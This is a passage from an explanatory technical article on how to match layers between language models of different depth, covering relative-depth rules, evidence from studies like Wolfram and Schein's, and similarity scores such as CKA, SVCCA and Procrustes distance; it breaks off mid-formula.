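# Matching Layers Between Neural Networks of Different Depth

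## What it means for layers of two networks to correspond

Layer matching means deciding which layer of one neural network corresponds to which layer of another. It matters mostly for large language models, because researchers inspect and adjust these models one layer at a time and developers release them in several sizes. Google's Gemma 2 family, for example, includes a model with 26 layers and another with 42. Someone who has found something useful at layer 20 of the smaller model will want to know which layer to look at in the larger one, and it probably isn't layer 20.

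### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. The length of the list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The activations for two inputs can then be close together or far apart, and we can move an activation in some direction.

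Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and send the vectors through a series of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a pair of blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns each token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

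Neither block overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its result to it, so that

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l,$$

where $x_l$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what attention adds and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a shared channel: every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its output back into it. Most layer matching for language models compares residual streams, so "the activation at layer 20" usually means the stream's vector at layer 20 for one token.

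The same layer number can refer to points one step apart in different papers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) reads the residual stream at the end of a layer, while *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reads it at the start. Some researchers also count layers from 0.

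Layer numbers do not carry over between models because networks can spread much the same computation over more or fewer layers. Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and concluded that they pass through much the same progression of internal states, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures". An experiment in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) supports this. Transformers of several depths, trained on the same data, showed the same pattern of similarity from layer to layer, spread over however many layers they had. Below some minimum depth, however, the network could not fit the whole computation and its predictions got worse.

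The coordinates do not correspond either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. So the fifth number in one model's activation has no special relation to the fifth number in another's, even when the two models have the same width, which they usually don't.

### What one might want to carry over

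A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input or of the model's state. The simplest probe is a direction $w$ that gives an activation $h$ the score $w^\top h$. The score is higher the further $h$ lies along $w$, and a higher score indicates the property more strongly. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, give the example of a probe that detects whether a model is about to answer incorrectly.

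A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change what the model does. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Chen and colleagues did this with English texts and their counterparts in another language. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations made the model answer in that language, although the prompt had not asked for it.

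The word "feature" covers any property of the input that a model represents internally, and many researchers think that a model represents most features as directions. There seem to be more features than dimensions, so they overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to pull them apart. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary,

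$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the directions and almost all of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE feature. One of Chen and colleagues' illustrations is a feature that responds to the last comma of a list. It would be active both in a sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears and in one about fostering cats, dogs and fish, whereas a food feature would be active only in the first. Features and steering vectors can also work together. The method in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a language-steering vector only at tokens where features specific to the original language are active, so that other text stays undisturbed.

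One may also want to carry over a claim about location, such as "this is decided in the middle layers". *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the correctness of an answer was easiest to read in Gemma-2-2B at layer 18 of 26, which corresponds proportionally to about layer 29 in a 42-layer model. Such claims are often less precise than they sound. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested probes at ten depths in three models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over three concepts, a layer about 0.44 of the way through each model scored within 0.004 of that model's best layer. When scores differ this little between layers, the best layers of two models can be at very different depths without the difference meaning much.

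### Four senses of "correspond"

Two layers can correspond by arranging inputs in a similar geometry. Wolfram and Schein fed 2,048 web texts to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. For one text, about training for ice climbing, they found the ten others with the closest activations in a given layer. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma shared seven of these ten neighbours, whereas two random sets of ten would be expected to share about 0.05. Many of the shared texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may have dominated both layers. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of the new ones.

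Another sense is that one layer's activations can be linearly converted into the other's. If $h_A$ is the activation in the source model and $h_B$ the activation in the target model for the same input, one looks for a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $b$ such that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

This function is an activation map, and it lets a probe or a steering vector move from one model to another. Convertibility is a looser requirement than similar geometry, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, and so change which inputs are neighbours. Researchers disagree about how loose the requirement should be. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) recount the argument for ignoring any invertible linear change because the next layer could undo it. They also recount the objection that if the activations have more dimensions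 than there are inputs, nearly any two sets of activations become equivalent. A map fitted to a thousand activations of width 2,304 may therefore fit them perfectly and still be useless, so it has to be tested on text not used in the fitting.

Correspondence can also mean that one layer can replace the other inside a working network. To test this, one runs the first model up to some layer, passes the output through a small trained connector (a stitching layer), and feeds the result into the remaining layers of the second model. If the joined network performs about as well as the second model did alone, the first model's layer counts as a replacement for the second's. Replacement may work in only one direction, which Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, illustrate with the input and output of a single layer. The input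 can always replace the output, since the layer itself can serve as the connector, but the reverse will probably fail if the layer discards information. They therefore require a good connector in both directions before calling two layers functionally similar.

In the most fine-grained sense, two layers correspond if they contain the same individual features. One can check whether the comma feature at layer 20 of one model has a partner at layer 33 of the other, then do the same with food features, animal features and so on. Some features may have a partner while others don't. When Chen and colleagues transferred features between two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, those tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

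### Passing one test and failing another

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that one layer can substitute for another even when the two share no features of interest. They trained one network to name the colour of a plain patch, without ever showing it a digit, and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then froze both networks, joined the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit network, and trained only the connector, using colour patches. The joined network labelled every patch correctly at every joining point they tried, while the digit network had 99.0% accuracy on its own task. The connector only had to map each colour to the region that the digit network associates with a particular digit. Clusters of random noise could be made to pass the same test in much the same way.

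One layer can sometimes replace another even when their geometry differs. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined networks with little loss even though a standard geometry score rated them as different. Some of these networks differed only in their random starting point. Almudévar and Ortega's theory accounts for part of this. Two layers that support the same task need not hold the same information about the input, because each may have discarded different information that the task did not need. Layers that do hold the same information can support all the same tasks.

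For language models, the gap appears between reading and steering. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three models from different families, using neutral text, and used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors. The probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. This is only a tendency, since nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set beforehand. Still, it suggests that the test for correspondence should depend on the purpose. A good linear map is largely enough to transfer a probe, but transferring a steering vector also requires evidence that it changes the target model's behaviour. Transferring an SAE feature requires a matching feature in the target model, and for a claim about a layer's position, comparing geometries may be enough.

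### A running pair and three possible outcomes

Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are a convenient running example. The first has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, and the second has 42 layers and a width of 3,584 (Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). They share a tokenizer, so the same text yields the same tokens in both and their activations can be paired token by token. Public SAEs, released as Gemma Scope, cover the layers of both models, and the method in *SLAM* (2026) uses them to avoid training new ones. The pair is also an easy case, because the Gemma Team trained both models to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher model, which makes them less independent than two models from rival companies. Success on this pair is therefore weaker evidence for a method than success across model families, though failure on it would be a serious problem.

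A search for the counterpart of a given layer may find a single layer that clearly stands out, but this does not always happen, even between networks of identical design. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained copies of small image networks from different random starts and measured how often a layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. With one common geometry score, this was true 96% of the time for a ResNet (a convolutional network) but only 35% of the time for a vision transformer.

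A search for a layer's counterpart may find several neighbouring layers that all match to some degree. Sudakov and colleagues trained maps between 42 ordered pairs of language models and let each target layer draw on any mixture of source layers. Deeper target layers generally drew on deeper source layers, but each drew on several adjacent ones. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the converted activations harder to match with the true ones.

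A layer of the larger model may also have no counterpart in the smaller one, which may lack the depth for some step of the computation or may never have learned the relevant feature. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models could be using much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, which would leave those features without counterparts in smaller models. It is hard to show that no counterpart exists, because the result depends on how flexible a map one allows. Almudévar and Ortega show that layers that look different under a rigid comparison can be equivalent under a more expressive one.

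The sensible first step, which takes the least work, is to guess by relative depth, taking the layer that lies the same fraction of the way through the other model. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, that is roughly layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. The second step is to measure the similarity of the layers around the guess, or of all pairs. Chen and colleagues did this with a correlation-based score and chose layer 33, close to the guess. The guess can be further off. In proportion, layer 10 of Llama's 32 would go with about layer 13 of Gemma-2-9B, yet layer 20 shared seven of its ten neighbours in the example above (which does not show that layer 20 was the best match). The third step is to fit an activation map between the chosen layers. The last is to test the transferred tool on its intended task beside a native tool, meaning one built directly on the target model. When Chen and colleagues tested language-steering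 vectors, the transferred vector did about as well as the native one for some languages and had almost no effect for others, although the layers and the map were the same throughout.

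## Choosing a layer by relative depth

Guessing a layer's counterpart by relative depth requires only the two models' layer counts. According to Sudakov and colleagues, most earlier work on mapping activations between language models chose layer pairs in advance, commonly by relative depth. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) still does this in one set-up, where it takes a probe trained at some relative depth in one model and applies it at the same relative depth in another.

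### The rule and its details

If the source model has $L_S$ layers and the target model has $L_T$, then source layer $l_S$ goes with target layer

$$l_T = \mathrm{round}\!\left(l_S \cdot \frac{L_T}{L_S}\right).$$

Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B maps to 20 × 42/26 = 32.3, so the guess is layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. Rounding changes the guess by at most half a layer, about 1% of the depth of a 42-layer model.

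When every layer of the target model needs a partner, it is easier to start from the target layer and calculate the source layer. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transferred directions associated with step-by-step reasoning between models of different sizes and intervened at every target layer. They found each source layer by multiplying the target layer's number by $L_S/L_T$ and rounding down, using layer 1 whenever the result was 0. Without that exception, layer 1 of Gemma-2-9B would get layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, since 26/42 is less than 1. This method pairs layers 32 and 33 of the larger model with layers 19 and 20 of the smaller (19.8 and 20.4 rounded down). Layer 20 of the smaller model is paired with layer 32 or 33 of the larger, depending on which model one starts from. Some neighbouring layers of the larger model share a partner when it is the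 target, and 16 of its 42 layers go unused when it is the source.

Layer numbers cause a similar ambiguity. The rule needs the number of layers an activation has already passed through, which depends on whether layers are counted from 0 or 1 and whether the residual stream is read before or after the layer. For layer 20, that number is 20 when counting from 1 and reading after the layer, or counting from 0 and reading before it. It is 21 when counting from 0 and reading after, and 19 when counting from 1 and reading before. Counts of 20, 21 and 19 correspond to points 32.3, 33.9 and 30.7 layers into Gemma-2-9B.

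If both models follow the same numbering convention, the error is small. Let $c$ be the number of completed layers minus the layer number, so that $c$ is −1, 0 or 1. Applying the rule directly to layer numbers is then off by $c\,(L_T/L_S - 1)$, which is at most 0.6 of a layer for the Gemma pair and 1.5 layers for a 32-layer source and an 80-layer target. Mixing conventions between the two models can add up to two more layers of error. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which studies models that share stored attention results instead of exchanging text, divides by $L-1$ instead, so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. If layer 20 is counted from 0, this gives 20/25 × 41 = 32.8, or layer 33.

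Choosing a layer that is off by one probably matters little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the residual streams at neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-70B often have a cosine similarity close to 1, the value for identical directions. This is only a rough guide to the effect of such an error, because a transformer's activations tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the input.

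### Counting back from the last layer

The main rival rule pairs the last layer of one model with the last layer of the other, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on:

$$l_T = l_S + (L_T - L_S).$$

Another rule matches layers by their distance from the last layer, which pairs layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B. *Cache-to-Cache* uses this rule because deeper layers typically hold higher-level meaning, and because it was simpler and did slightly better in experiments. However, the paper gives no numbers for that comparison, and its method matches stored attention keys and values, not residual streams. In Sudakov and colleagues' tests, this rule and relative depth gave similar results when the rest of the method was held fixed.

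The two answers differ by $(L_T - L_S)(1 - l_S/L_S)$ layers. For the Gemma pair, the difference is more than 15 layers at the start and zero at the end, so the choice of rule matters most for early layers. Counting back also leaves the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B without a partner. Counting forward from the first layer instead leaves the last 16 without one. Few people would use that rule for a whole model, but it describes the early layers of some pairs quite well.

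| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Same relative depth in Gemma-2-9B | Counting back from the end | Counting from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| 15 | 24 | 31 | 15 |
| 20 | 32 | 36 | 20 |
| 25 | 40 | 41 | 25 |

### Evidence from 24 models

Wolfram and Schein ran the broadest test of whether depth is a good guide. They used 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi institute TII, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and from 16 to 80 layers. One of them, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer. Eight were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions, and several of these were included alongside their base models, so the 276 possible pairs of models aren't independent evidence.

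The researchers drew 2,048 texts at random from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that consists mostly of news articles, and ran them all through every model. At the end of each layer they recorded the activation for the last token of each text. Then, for every layer separately, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours, judging closeness by the direction of the activations. To compare a layer of one model with a layer of another, they counted how many neighbours the two layers had in common for each text and averaged over the texts. Formally, if $D$ is the set of texts and $U_k(x, f)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ at layer $f$, the score for layers $f$ and $g$ is

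$$m_k(f, g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \bigl|\,U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g)\,\bigr|.$$

This is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It is 1 if the two layers agree on every neighbour of every text and 0 if they never agree. It only uses information about which texts are close together *within* each model, so the two models can have different widths and unrelated coordinates. (Other similarity scores, which the next section takes up, share this advantage.)

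If each layer picked neighbours at random, the expected score would be $k/(|D|-1)$, which is 10/2,047 or about 0.005. The score is averaged over so many texts that Wolfram and Schein put the chance of random picks scoring 0.4 or more on the order of $10^{-143{,}449}$. They give this result little weight, since no two working language models arrange texts at random. They care more about which pairs of layers score higher than about how high the scores are.

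For every pair of models, they built a matrix of similarity scores, with one row per layer of one model and one column per layer of the other. Across a wide range of models, the high scores formed a diagonal band from the first layers of both models to the last layers of both. Changing the number of neighbours, even to one, shifted the scores but left the band in place. Middle layers matched their counterparts about as closely as early and late layers did, which is encouraging because people often look for probes and steering vectors in the middle layers.

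The test for this pattern compares the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. A t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair of models, but it wrongly treats the cells as independent. All the cells in a row share one layer's activations, and neighbouring rows are similar because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap. They cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells, drew blocks at random with replacement, and assembled them into a scrambled matrix of the original size. Scrambling keeps the resemblance between neighbouring cells but removes any large-scale pattern. They made 100,000 scrambled matrices for each real one. The p-value is the fraction of these in which the near-diagonal cells exceed the rest by at least as much as in the real matrix. The largest p-value for any pair of models was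 0.00484 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. Because both are below 0.05, they conclude that every pair shows the diagonal pattern.

### What the test leaves open

How much this supports the relative-depth rule depends on what counts as "near" the diagonal. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, Wolfram and Schein count layer $i$ of the deeper model as near layer $j$ of the shallower one whenever

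$$j \le i \le j + (n - m).$$

Counting layers from the start gives the lower edge of this band, and counting back from the end gives the upper edge. The relative-depth line runs between them, starting near the lower edge and meeting the upper edge at the last layer. All three rules therefore lie within the band, so the test can't distinguish them.

The band covers a fraction $(n-m+1)/n$ of the matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with 32 and 42 layers, it allows each Llama layer a range of 10 Gemma layers and covers 26% of the cells. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, with 80 and 32 layers, the range is 48 layers and the band covers 61% of the cells. Most cells outside the band pair an early layer of one model with a late layer of the other. When both models have the same depth, the band shrinks to the exact diagonal and the test is strict, but all three rules then give the same answer.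 The test is therefore good evidence that different models go through their stages in the same order, but much weaker evidence that they do so in exact proportion.

The ice-climbing example that opens their paper pairs layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Counting back from the end gives exactly layer 20, while matching by proportional depth gives layer 13. Their second pair, layers 30 and 40, also fits counting back exactly, but proportional depth gives 39.4, which is too close to 40 to distinguish the two rules. These pairs are weak evidence for counting back, because the researchers never describe them as the best matches, the layer numbers are suspiciously round, and the neighbours come from a single text.

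Their plot of best matches is better evidence. For each layer of one model, it shows the depth of the most similar layer in the other, measured on all 2,048 texts, and the matches stay close to proportional depth. The researchers conclude that no pair they looked at deviates far from it. This is consistent with the opening example, because a layer may have high scores with a whole run of layers and still have its best match near the proportional one. The plot doesn't give the size of a typical miss, so someone using the rule can't tell whether to expect an error of one layer or five.

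The layer pairs that Chen and colleagues chose with their correlation-based score provide a small independent check on the relative-depth rule. For the Gemma models they chose layer 33, one away from the rule. They paired layer 3 of the 6-layer Pythia-70M with layer 4 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, where the rule gives 6. In GPT-2 they paired layer 6 of the 12-layer small model with layer 10 of the 24-layer medium model, where the rule gives 12. Counting back from the last layer gives 36, 9 and 18, which is further off in every case. Three pairs chosen with a different score don't settle the question, but they suggest that relative depth is the better first guess for layers in the middle of a model, and that a miss of two layers is not unusual.

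### Where the pattern bends or disappears

The rule does worst when the two models differ greatly in depth. Comparing Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, Wolfram and Schein found that the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to just a few of the smaller. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another, which blurred the diagonal there. They describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. If this holds up to layer 15, then layer 15 of Mistral-7B matches layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, whereas the rule gives layer 37 or 38. That error is more than a quarter of the larger model's depth, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that best matches are never far from proportional depth.

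They tentatively suggest that because every language model has to parse its input, the early layers may do the same work in the same number of steps whatever the model's size. The middle layers may do more abstract and more optional work, which a smaller model does in fewer layers. If so, a better rule for models of very different depths would match the first layers by layer number and the later ones by relative depth. The rule would need checking for each pair of models, since the best layer at which to switch presumably varies. The error here is also in the opposite direction from the one in the Llama and Gemma example, where the shared neighbours appeared later than relative depth would suggest, so no single correction to the rule would fix both.

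The pattern also depends on the text. Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Different models still shared many of the same neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers were all similar to one another, while the middle layers of different models were dissimilar. This seems to be because early and late layers group random strings by their last few characters, so that a string ending in "Uc" has other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours. A second layer and a second-to-last layer can therefore score highly together on such inputs without doing similar work, so a high score between two layers means little without the scores of the surrounding layers.

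Random strings are an extreme case, but ordinary text can weaken the pattern too. Film reviews gave much the same diagonal as news articles, but when one model processed book passages in English and the other processed the same passages in German, the scores were lower and the diagonal was faint. The middle layers of the two models were still more similar to each other than to early or late layers.

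Instruction tuning can make corresponding layers less similar, even in two models of identical design. The researchers compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two matched layer for layer. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the later layers were much less similar. The researchers suggest that the later layers may do the kind of work that instruction tuning changes most, or that the developers may have tuned only those layers. Either way, matching by relative depth pairs layer 35 with layer 35 in these two 42-layer models, which may be a poor match on the prompts that matter to users of a chat model. A layer match found on web text is therefore not enough for a tool meant to work on instructions.

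### The same computation over more layers

There is a separate line of evidence that does not rely on neighbours. Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger. With 28 and 48 layers, that makes 1,344 maps, and training them took 80 GPU-days (one GPU running for 80 days, or the equivalent). For each map they measured the relative error

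$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_l - f_{lm}(h^{1.5B}_m) \rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_l \rVert},$$

where $h^{1.5B}_m$ is the smaller model's activation at layer $m$, $h^{14B}_l$ is the larger model's activation at layer $l$, and $f_{lm}$ is the map between them.

They reasoned that if the larger model did something new in its extra layers, no layer of the smaller model would predict those layers well, and the number of predictable layers would be close to the smaller model's total. They found another diagonal. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but in general each layer of the larger model was best predicted by the smaller model's layer at the same relative depth. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, which goes through the same process in smaller steps. Two layers at the same relative depth would then match because both models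 are equally far through that process, which would explain why the rule works.

The experiment has limits, some of which the researchers point out. It covers only one pair of models from one developer, because of the cost. The researchers chose this pair because both models fit on a single GPU and because their depths differ more than those of the comparable newer Qwen 3 models. They also say that the test needs models that share a tokenizer and were trained independently by their developer, without distillation (training one model to imitate another). The Gemma pair fails the second condition, so a neat diagonal there would be less surprising. Even the best map may fit poorly, and the remaining error might come from the larger model doing something the smaller one can't. The diagonal is therefore better evidence about where layers correspond than about whether the larger model has learned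 anything new.

Another way to check the stretching idea is to find a landmark inside models of different depths and see where it falls. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) did this for Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* In roughly the first half of these models, layers tend to write vectors that partly cancel what is already in the residual stream, while later layers tend to reinforce it. On grade-school maths problems, the instruction-tuned models switched from cancelling to reinforcing at the 21st of 28 layers (1.5B and 7B), the 33rd of 48 (14B) and the 47th of 64 (32B). Starting from the smallest model, relative depth predicts the 36th layer for the 14B model and the 48th for the 32B model, much closer than the 41st and 57th predicted by counting back from the end.

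The same study shows how noisy such landmarks are. In the 1.5B model, the switch came at the 17th layer on a test of everyday language understanding, four layers earlier than on the maths problems. Another landmark was the layer at which the model's provisional guesses for the next token begin to agree with its final ones. On the maths problems, this was the 24th layer of the 1.5B model and the 27th of the 7B model. Both models have 28 layers, so any rule based only on layer counts must pair the 24th layer with the 24th, which would be three layers off for this purpose. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

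The stretching idea remains disputed as a general account. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) partly supports it, finding that most layers of large language models do similar work and don't build step by step on one another. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) complicates it by reporting that, on a relational reasoning task, models relied on more layers to combine information from different tokens as the chain of reasoning grew longer. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, had found no sign that harder problems use more depth. If the number of layers in use depends on the problem, the best match for a given layer may differ between easy and hard prompts, and a rule that gives one answer for every input can be right only on average.

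## Comparing every layer with every layer

Researchers can measure which layers correspond, rather than guess from layer counts, by scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other. The scores form a similarity matrix like Wolfram and Schein's. For the Gemma pair, the matrix has 26 rows and 42 columns, or 1,092 cells. Deriving a layer map from the matrix is a separate step, and two people can derive different maps from the same matrix.

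Instead of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, most other researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) or the Procrustes distance.

### Three scores for a pair of layers

Let $X$ be the matrix of activations at one layer of the source model, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each dimension, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the target model. The rows must be in the same order, but the number of columns can differ. All three scores start by subtracting each column's mean, so adding a constant vector to every activation does not change the scores.

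Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It compares inputs within each model before comparing the models. The table $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs at the source layer, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the target layer. Both tables are $n \times n$, whatever the widths. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and it simplifies to

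$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall size. A score of 0 means that no dimension of one layer correlates with any dimension of the other. Some researchers replace the dot product with an RBF kernel, which gives more weight to inputs that lie close together.

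SVCCA comes from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, and has two steps. It finds the perpendicular directions along which each layer's activations vary most and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variance, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise. Then it looks for one direction in each layer such that the two sets of readings correlate as strongly as possible, then for another pair uncorrelated with the previous one, and so on. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$-th pair, and the layers kept $m_X$ and $m_Y$ directions, the score is the average

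$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_X, m_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i.$$

The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one layer's cloud of points (reflections are allowed too) to fit the other's as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. If the layers differ in width, the narrower one can be padded with columns of zeros. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, which keeps the distance between 0 and 2. A smaller distance means the layers are more similar.

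Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves all three scores unchanged (for Procrustes, the division by size removes the effect of scaling). SVCCA also stays the same under any invertible linear change, as long as the 99% step keeps the same directions. It therefore suits finding layers that a linear map can convert into each other, while CKA and Procrustes suit finding layers with similar geometry. Kornblith and colleagues think ignoring every linear change discards too much, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, which largely determine the distances between inputs.

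Different scores can disagree widely about the same pair of layers. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions, with variances 9 and 1, and a layer of another model has the same large direction but a small direction that is unrelated to anything in the first layer. Linear CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. The Procrustes distance is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. SVCCA is only 0.5, because one direction matches perfectly and the other not at all.

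### What distorts the scores

The example turns out this way because variance counts roughly quadratically in CKA and linearly in Procrustes. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirmed this on neural recordings by altering one direction at a time. CKA responded to the square of the altered direction's variance, while a close relative of the Procrustes distance responded to the variance itself. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine a CKA score almost entirely.

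Ding and colleagues measured how much damage to a layer a similarity score can miss. They deleted principal components (directions of variance) from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a score as detecting the damage once it rated the stripped layer as further from the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from another random start. CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the components were gone, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes detected it at about 85% of components, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted relative of SVCCA, at about 55%, with the probe at 75%. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that a probe or a steering vector will carry over, because either may depend on a direction with little variance.

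CKA can also be low for layers that do the same work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a layer and a copy of it with strong, irrelevant noise added in many dimensions. If the original signal occupies $k$ dimensions and there are $n$ inputs, CKA between the two falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, although the copy still contains the whole signal. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicated features alone can push linear CKA towards zero for two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose the function needs two uncorrelated features. One network could hold a hundred copies of the first feature and the other network a hundred copies of the second, and each network's geometry would then mostly reflect the feature it duplicated.

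A single input can also distort CKA. Moving its activation far enough from the others can push the score almost to zero, because that input then dominates $XX^\top$ but not $YY^\top$. If it dominates both matrices, the score is close to 1 instead. In language models, the first token often has a far larger activation than the rest, so including it could make all the middle layers look alike.

The choice of tokens affects the matrix in other ways. Chen and colleagues leave out all special tokens when fitting their activation maps. Wolfram and Schein use only the last token of each text, and others average over all the tokens in a prompt. The last token carries whatever the model needs for its next prediction, while an average smooths away most of what belongs to single words. Using every token gives many more rows for the same amount of compute, but tokens from one text are related, so 10,000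 tokens from 20 texts provide much less information than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score that ignores invertible linear changes makes nearly any two layers look equivalent when they have more dimensions than there are inputs. With 2,048 texts and one token from each, plain canonical correlation (SVCCA without its 99% step) would rate every layer of Gemma-2-2B a perfect match for every layer of Gemma-2-9B, since both models are wider than 2,048. The 99% step helps only if it leaves far fewer directions than inputs.

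CKA still works in this situation, but it no longer starts from zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its score for two unrelated layers grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For pure noise spread evenly over all dimensions, the expected score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_X\,p_Y}{(n+p_X)(n+p_Y)}},$$

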